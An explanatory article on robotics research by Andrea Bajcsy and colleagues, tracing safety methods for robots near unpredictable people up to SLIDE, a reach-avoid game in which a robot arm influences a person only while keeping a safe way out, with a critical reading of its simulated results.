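# Andrea Bajcsy on robots that influence people safely

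## How robot safety models treated people before 2024

Andrea Bajcsy is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) who studies how robots can stay safe around people whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. For example, a person and a robot arm might reach across the same table for one of two mugs or two bottles, neither knowing which object the other is reaching for. If the robot reaches for a bottle early enough, the person may settle for a mug and both will finish sooner, but if the person keeps reaching for the same bottle, the arms will collide.

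Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) tested a method they named SLIDE on a simulated version of this table in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*. SLIDE lets a robot influence a person, meaning that its actions change what the person does, but only while the robot still has a safe way out. Changliu Liu, who runs a control lab at CMU, brought methods for building safety controllers. The Intelligent Control Lab's *Research Overview* traces these methods to her doctoral work. Ravi Pandya, a doctoral student of both Liu and Bajcsy, had already worked with Liu on forecasting a person's motion from the robot's plan.

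Before 2024, Bajcsy was already studying what a robot should do when its model of a person is wrong. In her Berkeley dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), she warned that by trusting such models blindly, "robots might confidently plan unsafe behaviors around people". Three papers she co-wrote between 2018 and 2023 address that question and lead up to SLIDE.

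### Staying safe and finishing the task

In control theory terms, the *state* of the two arms is their joint angles, speeds and anything else the model tracks at one instant. An *action* is what an arm does next, here the torque it applies at its joints. The current state and both arms' actions determine the next state. Designers choose a *target set* of states that count as success (the robot's hand is at a mug or a bottle) and a *failure set* of states the robot must never enter (the arms collide).

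In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to reach the target set without ever entering the failure set, while an opponent tries to stop it. Solving the game means finding every state from which the robot can win against the opponent's best play, and the robot actions that win from there. Designers use the opponent to find out how badly things could go, even if they don't think the people at the tables are hostile. They also choose the range of actions the opponent may take, called its *control bound*. Narrowing the bound lets the robot win from more states but raises the risk that a real person will do something outside it.

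The robot also needs a *belief* about the person, which is a set of possible behaviours with a probability for each. For example, it might assign a 70% probability to the person reaching for the blue bottle and 30% to the person reaching for the yellow mug. It updates these probabilities as it watches the person's hand.

Finally, a *safety filter* checks each action that the robot's ordinary planner proposes and replaces it if it would make a later failure unavoidable. The filter has to look ahead because an arm at full speed cannot stop instantly, so waiting until the arms were about to touch would often be too late.

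None of this guarantees that the robot gets its mug, because safety only means that no collision happens. Finishing the task is a separate goal, which control engineers call liveness, and it's easy to gain one by giving up the other. For example, a robot arm that stays folded in its corner of the table will hardly ever hit anyone, but it will never fetch anything.

### Three pictures of a person

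Solving such a game, or planning at all, requires an assumption about what the person might do. The simplest approach is to treat the person as a moving obstacle. The robot forecasts the path of the hand and plans around that path as if it were fixed. A forecast that ignores the robot's own plan is called a *marginal prediction*.

When a robot and a person reach for objects on the same table, relying on a forecast of the person's motion goes wrong in two ways. If the robot predicts that the person will reach for a bottle but they turn towards a mug, it may reach straight into their path. Even if the forecast is right about what the person would do when left alone, the robot gives up a bottle that the person would happily have swapped for something else.

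A robot that treats people as obstacles can get stuck in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem: past a certain level of complexity, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot halts or makes pointless detours. They argued that better forecasts of where people will walk would do little to help, even though forecasts get vaguer the further ahead they extend, until they cover the whole floor. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was about to walk, those paths would leave no gap in a dense enough crowd, so long as the robot assumed that nobody would move to let it through. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this cannot find openings that would appear only once the robot moved.

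Leaving people's cooperation out of the model does not make a robot safer. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, found that a planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their cooperative planner. Unnecessary evasive manoeuvres also carry risks.

A more cautious designer can treat the person as a worst-case adversary. The control bound then covers everything a human arm can physically do, and the robot enters only those states from which it could still stay safe whatever the person does. This guarantee doesn't depend on a forecast of the person's behavior. But the robot waits a lot, because a hand that might swing towards any object at any moment makes every reach look dangerous. In one run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate, the worst-case robot kept its arm far from all four objects until the human arm had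 moved out of the way, and only then went for a mug. The robot freezes as it does with the obstacle planner, but here the cause is an assumption that the person will get in the way, rather than a model that leaves out the chance that they will make room.

The remaining option is to model a person who responds to the robot. A robot using this model predicts that if it reaches for the bottle, the person will go for a mug instead, so it reaches. When the prediction is right, no other approach is faster. When the person is stubborn or isn't looking, the robot moves toward the place where the person's hand will be, because it predicted that the hand would be gone. That mistake is worse than the obstacle planner's caution, so a good model of influence isn't enough to make a robot safe.

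### Steps towards a person who responds, 2016 to 2023

Cars came first. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, objected that cars which predict other drivers' paths and stay out of the way end up driving defensively and are hard for others to read. Their own car evaluates each plan by the reply it would provoke:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

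Here $x$ is the current state, $u_R$ a candidate plan for the car, $R_R$ the car's reward, and $u_H^*(x, u_R)$ the driver's best reply to that plan. Computing this reply requires knowing what drivers care about. Sadigh and colleagues estimated this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

The optimisation produced some recognisable driving behaviours that nobody had programmed in. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. On a poster about the same work, Sadigh and colleagues compared two merges. A car that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind them, while one that expected the human to brake merged ahead. Their user study suggested that real drivers changed their behaviour in the intended directions.

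Modelling how people would respond to a robot's actions let the robot take opportunities it had missed when it treated people as obstacles. But the robot then relied on the predicted response, with no separate check on whether the driver in the next lane matched the model.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, took on the problem of a wrong model, in a simpler setting. A small quadcopter has to cross a room in which a person is walking. The robot assumes that the person is more likely to take steps that bring them efficiently to a goal:

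$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta) \propto e^{\beta Q_H(x_H, u_H)}$$

$Q_H$ scores how good a step $u_H$ is for someone at position $x_H$ who wants to reach that goal. The coefficient $\beta$ is usually called rationality. When it is zero, the modelled person steps at random, and as it grows, their choices approach optimal. Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ instead as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who swerves around a coffee spill that the robot can't see is acting sensibly, but the model doesn't account for the spill.

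The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule with every step it observes. If the person walks straight to the goal, higher values become more likely and the forecast stays narrow. If they veer off, lower values become more likely, the forecast spreads out, and the quadcopter keeps farther away. Older observations count for less, so confidence can recover. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, after allowing for the furthest the quadcopter could drift from its plan. That figure is somewhat optimistic, as Fisac and colleagues acknowledge, because they approximate the risk of a whole path by its riskiest moment and rely on constant replanning to correct for it.

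The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. In the coffee-spill scenario, the adaptive robot generally stayed farther from the person than robots with fixed high or fixed low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner than either. The low-confidence result is surprising, since one would expect a robot with little confidence in its predictions to keep well clear. When the model was complete, all three robots did about equally well, so the extra caution had little downside. Work on the idea continues with *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which is aimed at making such predictions faster.

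The person in the 2018 model is still a moving obstacle. Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that the human does not react to the robot, which is reasonable for a small drone meant to keep out of everyone's way. At the table, this assumption would be a handicap. The robot would quickly detect that the person's hand had left the predicted path, but it could never count on the person to yield.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), by Tian, Sun, Bajcsy and colleagues, combines the two ideas. The three named authors contributed equally, and the paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2022. It considers a robot car that merges near a human driver, with a safety filter on top of the car's planner. The filter normally works from the worst case. It computes the set of states from which the robot could no longer guarantee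 avoiding a crash, and takes control when the car reaches the edge of that set. Allowing for more possible actions by the human driver makes the set larger, so the filter intervenes more often.

To shrink the control bound, Tian and colleagues model the driver as a player in a leader-follower game. A leader picks a course expecting the other car to adapt, and a follower adapts. The robot infers the driver's role from their recent motion and uses the same $\beta$ as before to represent how well either role explains them. It then discards very improbable trajectories and guards against the range of accelerations and turns in the rest. The bound is narrow when a driver slows down to let the robot in. If neither role fits the driver, $\beta$ falls, almost no trajectory looks improbable, and the bound widens towards the worst case.

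In simulated roundabout merges with a driver who behaved as the game model assumed, the new filter overrode the planner for an average of 4.7 time steps per run, compared with 23.3 for the worst-case filter. Neither filter had a collision. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the new filter averaged 41.7 time steps and the worst-case filter 42.1, so the two behaved almost the same, as intended.

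Two further tests show why the robot needed both parts. Without the confidence estimate, the robot relied on the game model even with the distracted driver, and the collision rate rose from zero to 25%. With the confidence estimate but a model of people who don't react, which is essentially the 2018 approach, the robot had no collisions but 24.7 overrides against a perfectly cooperative driver. A model that leaves out people's reactions predicts a responsive person poorly, so the robot's confidence in the model falls and it becomes cautious just when the person is making room for it.

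These samples are small, with 20 simulated interactions per condition in the main comparison. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The new filter flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the worst-case filter did, but it still flagged some that the drivers had handled without it.

The filter updated its belief about the driver as it ran, but each time it computed which states were unsafe, it assumed that belief would stay fixed over the whole look-ahead. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deception Game*, which Bajcsy also co-wrote, that this assumption makes robots too cautious and, in extreme cases, dangerous. A robot that expects to be able to tell a pedestrian from a Segway rider soon can plan differently from one that expects to remain uncertain.

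Their solution was to make the robot's belief part of the state. In the resulting reach-avoid game, every action by the person changes both their position and what the robot thinks they are. The opponent can exploit this by mixing pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to keep the robot uncertain before trying to cause a collision, hence the title. The robot can respond with moves that make the person reveal which they are. In one simulated run, the car steered left, which drew the person into a movement that exposed them as a pedestrian. Pedestrians can't double back as fast as Segways, so the car could then safely turn right and pass in front.

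An opponent who could do anything at all would bring back the worst case, so Hu and colleagues restrict it with what they call the *inference hypothesis*: the person's next action lies within the range that the robot's predictor considers likely enough. If $\mathcal{U}_\theta(x)$ is the set of actions open to a person of type $\theta$, and $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the robot gives to that type, the control bound is

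$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}(x, b) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} \mathcal{U}_\theta(x)$$

for a threshold $\epsilon$ that the designer sets. A type that falls below the threshold is only set aside. It comes back as soon as the evidence lifts it again, and the calculation allows for that in advance.

On a road-crossing problem small enough to solve numerically to high accuracy, the Deception Game car had no failures in 1,000 simulated trials and finished in 4.73 seconds on average. A car that guarded against both types of person throughout also had no failures but took 6.27 seconds. A car that assumed the person was the most likely type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials. The Deception Game car therefore matched the fully cautious car's safety record and was nearly as fast as the less cautious one, but only while the inference hypothesis held. When the simulated person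 could act like types the robot had nearly ruled out, the Deception Game car failed in 3.3% of trials, while the fully cautious car still had no failures.

The gap gets much wider in a larger version of the problem, where Hu and colleagues had to approximate the solution with reinforcement learning and could no longer offer a theoretical guarantee. Their car failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary that kept to the hypothesis, and in 36.4% against one trained to cause trouble and free to violate it. The cautious car failed in only 8.1% of the latter trials, but it failed or timed out in 84.4% of them. In one scenario it stopped in the road, which Hu and colleagues describe using Trautman and Krause's term, the freezing robot problem.

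The 2023 method also predicted the person's behavior from what had happened so far, without accounting for the robot's future plan. The prediction used in its game was therefore marginal. At the table, such a robot could quickly infer that the person was heading for the blue bottle and plan for the possibility that they would change their mind. But it could not predict that it would cause that change by reaching for the bottle first.

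## The 2024 game that lets a robot use its influence

SLIDE adds this link by making the robot's own plan an input to the forecast. The forecast limits what the opponent in a reach-avoid game may do. In principle, the robot reaches for the bottle only if it could win against every action the opponent may still take.

### The standard game

To solve a reach-avoid game, engineers compute a *value function*, which gives each state a number showing whether the robot can still win from there. Pandya and colleagues start from the standard equation for it, known as the Isaacs equation:

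$$V(x) = \max\Big\{ g(x),\ \min\big\{ l(x),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

Here $x$ is the current state of both arms, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the next actions of the robot and the human, and $x^+$ is the state that follows. The designer supplies $g$ and $l$. The function $g$ is above zero in the failure set. It could be a safety distance of 5 centimetres minus the gap between the arms, so that a gap of 25 centimetres gives −0.2 metres. The function $l$ is zero or below in the target set. It could be the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest object, minus a small tolerance. The robot can win from any state where $V$ is zero or below.

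The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum over $u_H$ picks the human action that leaves the robot worst off, and the minimum over $u_R$ picks the robot action whose worst outcome is least bad. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the human can respond to the robot's action instead of having to guess it. The minimum with $l(x)$ accounts for the robot reaching its goal. If its hand is already at a mug, $l(x)$ is zero or below, so the inner value is too, whatever might happen later. The outer maximum with $g(x)$ makes a collision override everything else, even if the robot is holding the mug.

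$V$ appears on both sides of the equation, so a solver starts with a guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

The equation also defines a "safe way out" precisely. If $V$ is zero or below and the robot has not yet reached an object, some robot action keeps $V$ at zero or below in the next state, whatever the opponent does. The robot can keep choosing such actions until it arrives.

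A positive value is harder to interpret because it can mean that the opponent can force a collision, or only that the opponent can keep the robot from ever reaching any object. The game also ends when the robot reaches an object, so a winning value does not guarantee anything about what happens afterward.

Pandya and colleagues replace the equation's worst-case range of human actions with one that depends on a forecast, and they add the robot's belief to the state.

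### Forecasts that depend on the robot's plan

A *conditional prediction* is a forecast of the person's motion that depends on the robot's planned motion. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, built a model that makes such predictions for self-driving cars, to answer questions such as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" For two cars A and B, the marginal prediction is a distribution $p(s^B)$ over B's future paths. The conditional prediction is $p(s^B \mid s^A)$, the distribution given that A follows the path $s^A$.

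Their neural network outputs several possible paths for B, each with a probability and some uncertainty around it. They trained it on recorded traffic. In 95% of the training examples, the network received the path that A later took, as if it were A's plan. In the rest it received no plan, so the same network could also make marginal predictions. Giving the network A's path cut the average error by about 10%.

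Pandya and colleagues use a much smaller network. Large datasets of arms working at the same table are scarce, so they trained it on simulated encounters. Its inputs are the positions of both hands over the last second, the locations and types of the four objects, and the robot hand's planned path for the next two seconds. It outputs several possible behaviours for the person's next second, each with a probability and a spread of likely joint torques. These predictions make up the robot's belief. The marginal version, which they built for comparison, takes the same inputs except the planned path.

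But a forecast can change with the robot's plan without capturing the robot's influence. Suppose in recorded data, robots mostly reached for the bottle when the person was already moving towards a mug. A network trained on this data would predict that people take a mug whenever the robot reaches for the bottle, even if the reach had no effect on anyone.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that conditional predictions can be overconfident about a robot's influence, which makes them risky to plan with. They want the model to treat the plan as an intervention, something the robot imposes on the situation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the similar distinction that a forecast that takes an action as input does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action the robot didn't choose.

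The measure of interaction that Tolstaya and colleagues propose has the same limitation. They score A's influence on B by how far the conditional forecast departs from the marginal one, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(s^B \mid s^A)\ \big\|\ p(s^B)\,\big]$$

Averaging this over A's possible paths gives the mutual information between the two cars' paths. Mutual information is symmetric, so the score is the same whether A influences B or B influences A.

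SLIDE's data should suffer less from this problem than recorded traffic does, because the simulation picks both arms' initial goals at random and the simulated person is designed to react to the robot. The objection would matter much more for a network trained on recordings of real people.

### From the forecast to the control bound

To turn the forecast into a control bound, Pandya and colleagues first take each possible behaviour $\theta$ separately. They keep the sequences of human actions whose likelihood, given the robot's plan $\mathbf{u}_R$, is at least a threshold $\delta$. The lowest and highest actions anywhere in those sequences mark the ends of a range, $\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R; \theta)$. As in the Deception Game, they then drop every behaviour whose probability $b(\theta)$ is below a second threshold, $\epsilon$, and combine the ranges of the others:

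$$\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} \mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R; \theta)$$

As an invented example, suppose that the human's elbow can apply any torque from −10 to 10 and that the robot plans to reach for the bottle. The forecast contains these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Likely torques | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a mug | 2 to 6 | 0.75 |
| Hesitate | −1 to 1 | 0.20 |
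| Keep going for the bottle | −7 to −3 | 0.05 |

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the opponent may use torques from 2 to 6 and from −1 to 1. It may not use −5, because the robot has dropped the behaviour that includes it, or 8, because no behaviour in the forecast includes it.

Within these ranges, the opponent doesn't have to follow the forecast's timing. If the predicted torque for switching to a mug rises gradually from 2 to 6, the opponent can apply 6 at once or jump back and forth. This partly protects the robot against a person who does roughly what the network predicted but with different timing.

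SLIDE therefore relies on the same inference hypothesis, which here is that the person's next action lies in one of the remaining ranges. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero brought back the fully cautious robot in the Deception Game, but it doesn't restore the worst case in SLIDE, because $\delta$ also trims each range. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the opponent in the example could use −5 but still not 8. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing $\epsilon$ by testing the forecaster on a large dataset, which also requires that the people in the dataset behave like the people the robot will meet.

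### Planning for a belief that will change

Because the control bound depends on the belief, SLIDE follows the Deception Game in making the belief part of the state. With the extended state $x_e = (x, b)$, the equation becomes

$$V(x_e) = \max\Big\{ g(x_e),\ \min\big\{ l(x_e),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H \in\, \mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)} V(x_e^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

Pandya and colleagues have no explicit formula for how the belief changes. They simply run the forecaster again after every simulated step.

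Planning ahead for these changes lets the robot start a movement that it can still abandon. If a short movement towards the bottle would reveal whether the person will give it up, the robot has to allow for both reactions only until the person's response rules one out. It can then continue towards the bottle or turn to a mug.

The game models the robot's influence in a similar way. When the robot moves its hand, it can change both the plan used in the next forecast and the actions available to the opponent. The robot can therefore learn in training that moving towards one object gets the person out of its way more effectively than moving towards another.

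### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. The arms are 25 centimetres apart and the robot's hand is some way from every object, so $g = -0.2$ and $l = 0.5$. The robot can reach for the bottle or wait. The value of the next state depends on what the person does:

| Robot's action | Person yields | Person doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Wait | −0.05 | −0.05 |

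The worst-case robot has to allow for both responses. Reaching could lead to +0.4, while waiting leads to −0.05 at worst, so it waits:

$$V = \max\{-0.2,\ \min\{0.5,\ -0.05\}\} = -0.05$$

Now suppose that the nominal plan is "reach", and that the forecast for this plan leaves yielding as the only possibility. Reaching now leads to −0.3, which is better than −0.05, so the robot reaches:

$$V = \max\{-0.2,\ \min\{0.5,\ -0.3\}\} = -0.2$$

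The result is −0.2 rather than −0.3 because a state can never score better than its current safety margin $g$.

The forecast will usually leave some doubt. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the forecast gives "won't yield" a probability of 0.2. That is above the threshold, so the opponent can still refuse to yield, and the robot waits again. A robot that averaged over the two responses would have reached, since $0.8 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.4 = -0.16$. SLIDE uses the probability only to decide whether a behaviour stays in the game, so a behaviour with a probability of 0.2 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.9.

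If the probability of "won't yield" falls to 0.05, the robot stops planning for that behaviour and reaches. If the person then fails to yield, the robot is in a state with a value of +0.4, where it has no guaranteed way to avoid a collision. It may still avoid one, because the person isn't trying to collide and the robot can react. A small error in the forecast can change the robot's decision, since it waits at a probability of 0.11 and reaches at 0.09.

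### Training the robot against an adversary

Engineers can solve these equations on a grid if the state has no more than about six dimensions. The five-dimensional model of a small race car in *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) needed about 91 million grid values. SLIDE's state has 39 dimensions, 24 for the arms and their surroundings and 15 for the belief. A grid with just ten points per dimension would need $10^{39}$ values.

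Pandya and colleagues therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, building on ISAACS. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates $V$, and policies for the robot and the simulated human adversary. At each step of a simulated encounter, a simple controller produces a nominal plan that takes the robot's hand to the closest object. The forecaster uses this plan to produce the belief and the control bound, and then each policy chooses an action. If the adversary's action is outside the bound, the simulation *projects* it, which means replacing it with an action inside the bound. In the elbow example, a torque of 8 would become 6.

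The arms then move, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic so that its estimates fit the equation better. It also adjusts the robot's policy to favor actions with lower estimates and the adversary's policy to favor actions with higher ones. Over many encounters, each policy improves against the other.

A weak adversary would leave the robot with dangerous habits, so Hsu and colleagues strengthen it in several ways. They update the adversary more often than the robot, and they also train the robot against some earlier adversaries so that it doesn't adapt to just one opponent. Before joint training, they train the robot alone and then train an adversary against that fixed robot. Pandya and colleagues also pretrain both sides. Training SLIDE took 61 hours on one graphics card, compared with 28 hours for the version with marginal predictions and 5 for the worst-case version, which needs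 no forecasts.

The training also changes the equation slightly, by giving less weight to the future. In ISAACS, the robot only has to avoid failure. With signs flipped to match the equations above, and leaving out the randomness in the policies, the discounted version is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H} \max\{g(x),\ V(x^+)\}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. *MAGICS* (2024), which presents a related training method, interprets the discount as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the episode ends at once. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the original equation returns. Until then, the discount can hide a narrow loss. For example, take $g = -0.2$ and a next state worth +0.02. The exact value is +0.02, so the robot cannot guarantee its safety. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value is −0.002, which counts as safe.

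After training, the robot runs its policy without the adversary, and no separate safety filter checks its actions. At each step, the policy takes the current state and a new forecast and outputs an action.

### What the guarantee rests on

Hu and colleagues prove that in the Deception Game, if the opponent stays within the control bound at every step, the robot has a strategy that reaches the target without failure from any state with a winning value. The same reasoning should apply to SLIDE's equation if the inference hypothesis holds throughout and $V$ is the exact solution. The model of the arms must also be right, because in SLIDE's equation the next state follows exactly from the current one and the two actions, whereas the Deception Game allowed for limited disturbances to the motion and errors in what the robot observes.

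A learned approximation lacks this guarantee, because the critic can give a losing state a winning value and the policy can choose the wrong action even in a state it could win from. Training may also end at the wrong solution. *MAGICS* proves that its training converges, but only locally, so the result can depend on where training starts.

Hsu and colleagues could measure such errors because their race car was simple enough to solve on a grid as well. Their adversary represented modelling errors and outside disturbances. Against the worst possible disturbances, the trained controller failed from 10.4% of the states where the exact solution stayed safe. The trained adversary missed some of these failures. From 12% of the states where the controller could fail, a simulated run against that adversary ended safely. A robot trained with SLIDE could therefore beat its training opponent every time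 and still lose to a person who stays within the control bound.

Hsu and colleagues restored a guarantee by using the trained policy as a fallback inside a safety filter. Before the car acts, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback and computes every position the car could reach under any allowed disturbance. If any of those positions touches the failure set, the filter blocks the action. With a look-ahead of 50 steps, the car stayed safe in every test, while a filter that relied only on the critic's value kept it safe in 94%. SLIDE has no such check, and Pandya and colleagues leave verifying its value function to future work. The filter would be harder to adapt to SLIDE because it would have to account for every human action within a bound that changes with each forecast.

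Even an exact solution would leave a problem with the control bound. The forecast assumes the robot will follow the nominal plan to the closest object, but the trained policy is free to do something else. Suppose the closest object is a bottle and the forecast is that the person will therefore take a mug. If the policy turns the robot towards a mug instead, the person will react to that, and may do something the forecast left out. The guarantee would still hold formally, but the inference hypothesis would be much less plausible.

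This seems to have happened in a run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate. The robot with marginal predictions chose the yellow mug, the object closest to it. SLIDE went for the blue bottle from the same starting position, so its nominal plan presumably pointed to the mug at first. Once the robot's hand was closer to the bottle, the plan would have switched to the bottle and the forecast would have matched what the robot was doing. Until then, the robot would have been trying to influence the person by moving toward the bottle while predicting their response to a move toward the mug.

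## What the simulated tests found

Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE on a flat, simulated version of the table. Each arm has two links and moves in a plane, so gravity doesn't affect it, and the robot can push harder than the human. Two mugs and two bottles are on the table, and the robot has 15 seconds to reach any one of them with its hand without hitting the human arm.

The simulated human watches the robot's torques and estimates how likely each object is to be the robot's target. If the most likely object has a probability above 0.3 and is the same type as the human's own target, the human switches to the object it considers least likely to be the robot's target. With four objects, a human with no information would give each a probability of 0.25, so the robot only has to move slightly towards a bottle to make a human who is reaching for a bottle switch. The human switches even if the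 two arms were heading for different bottles.

Pandya and colleagues built this influence into the simulation so that they could control how the human responds and isolate the effect of modelling it. The test can therefore show whether a robot finds and uses the built-in influence, but not how often a real person would give way.

### Five robots at the same table

The simplest robot in the comparison drives its arm to an object with a standard motion controller and no safety measures. Another adds a basic version of the Safe Set Algorithm, which Liu co-developed. The algorithm computes an index of how dangerous the current state is and corrects actions that would let the index get too high. The remaining three (the worst-case robot, the one with marginal predictions, and SLIDE) learn to play the reach-avoid game.

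Each robot played 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The timeouts below are the trials left over after subtracting collisions and completions.

| Robot | Collided | Reached an object | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Basic Safe Set Algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 28.6% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal prediction | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
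| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE had the most collisions of the three game-playing robots, but the difference is tiny: 19 collisions against 14 for the worst-case robot. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.019 \times 0.981}{1000} + \frac{0.014 \times 0.986}{1000}} \approx 0.0057$$

or 0.57 percentage points, which is more than the gap of 0.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to +1.6 points. SLIDE could be slightly safer than the worst-case robot, or it could collide about twice as often. Pandya (2025), in *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, his doctoral thesis, concludes that reasoning about influence can make interactions more efficient "without sacrificing safety". The trials are consistent with that, but there are too few of them to establish it.

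The worst-case robot uses no forecasts, so a wrong forecast can't have caused its 14 collisions. Either the learned policy made mistakes, or some trials started in positions from which the robot could not guarantee a win. SLIDE had five more collisions than the worst-case robot, a smaller number than these 14.

The difference in speed is much clearer. SLIDE was 0.6 seconds (24%) faster than the robot with marginal predictions, with a standard error of only about 0.05 seconds. Part of the worst-case robot's slowness comes from its timeouts. If each timeout enters the average as 15 seconds, removing them brings both the worst-case and the marginal robot to about 2.4 seconds. Marginal predictions would then have reduced timeouts but hardly sped up ordinary trials, while SLIDE would still be half a second faster. SLIDE also took more than twice as long to train as the marginal robot. Pandya and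 colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference between the methods could be due to luck in training.

The other two robots are weak baselines. Pandya and colleagues explain that they tuned the Safe Set Algorithm's danger index by hand, so it sometimes required corrections that the arm's motors could not deliver. They expect the algorithm to come close to the worst-case robot's performance with a better-constructed index, though it would still lack a policy trained to reach objects. The robot with no safety measures also lacks a trained policy, which probably explains why it took longer than SLIDE. Its standard controller does not learn which object to go for or how hard to push, as a trained policy can.

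### Where the extra speed comes from

To see what the robot's plan adds to a forecast, Pandya and colleagues compared the two forecasters on 100 simulated encounters that neither had trained on. These gave 14,000 moments to predict from. Pandya and colleagues call 2,457 of those moments interactive because the human was changing its target or was within a time step of doing so.

At interactive moments, the conditional forecast of where the human's hand would end up was off by 0.30 on average, and the marginal forecast by 0.40 (the paper gives no units). At other moments, the errors were 0.04 and 0.07. Knowing the robot's plan therefore reduced the error in both cases, and by a larger proportion when the human was not changing its mind.

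The control bounds show the same pattern more strongly. The human's full range of torque is 20 at each of its two joints, and the forecasts cut it down as follows:

| Moments | Marginal bound | Conditional bound | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 13.8 and 13.6 | 12.7 and 12.9 | 8% and 5% |
| All others | 11.9 and 12.5 | 6.7 and 7.3 | 44% and 42% |

SLIDE's opponent had much less freedom than the marginal robot's when the human wasn't changing course, but nearly as much while the human was switching. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that the robot foresees the human yielding and so has less to guard against at that moment. A likely reason is that the forecaster can also use the robot's plan to predict when the human will keep going the same way. If the robot is going for a mug, a human on the way to a bottle has no reason to turn, but a forecaster without the plan has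 to allow for a turn anyway.

Influence could still explain part of the result, because once the robot has made the human switch, the moments that follow count as non-interactive and the robot benefits from the narrow bound. In the run where SLIDE went for the blue bottle, the human gave up that bottle after 1.2 seconds.

In a later test that bears on this more directly, Pandya and colleagues ran SLIDE with a stubborn human who never changes target. SLIDE took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 with a human it could influence. If most of its speed came from getting the human to change target, it should have slowed by much more than 0.1 seconds. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sharper forecasts and from the robot's readiness to pick a different object. This is not conclusive, since a stubborn human may be easier for any robot to work around, and there is no stubborn-human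 result for the marginal robot to compare with. Influence may also matter a lot in the few trials where both arms reach for the same object, but barely affect an average over random starting positions.

### Humans the forecaster had not seen

The stubborn human was one of two that behaved differently from the human in the training data. The other, which Pandya and colleagues call adversarial, always goes for the object it thinks the robot wants. Each faced SLIDE in 1,000 trials:

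| Simulated human | Collided | Reached an object | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be influenced | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Adversarial | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE coped with the stubborn human because the training human also kept heading towards the same object most of the time. The forecaster usually gives that behaviour a probability above the threshold, so the opponent could use it during training and the robot learned to deal with it. In one run, SLIDE first tried to make a stubborn human give way, then backed off after a few time steps and took the blue bottle instead.

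The adversarial human does what the training human was programmed to avoid. When the robot moves towards an object, the human is forecast to move away but comes closer instead. The human's actions can then fall outside the control bound, which breaks the inference hypothesis, and the robot was not trained against them. Collisions doubled from 19 to 38, too large a change to attribute to sampling error. Pandya and colleagues find it promising that the collision rate did not rise catastrophically. But this human only picks awkward targets and isn't trying to hit the robot, so the test is much milder than the worst case.

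Pandya and colleagues did not report how the other robots did against either human. That is unfortunate, because the worst-case robot should have its advantage against the adversarial human. If that robot's figure had stayed at 1.4%, the comparison would have shown how much SLIDE's reliance on forecasts hurts it, but if the figure had also doubled, the problem would be with the learned policies in general.

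### Still no people and no physical robot

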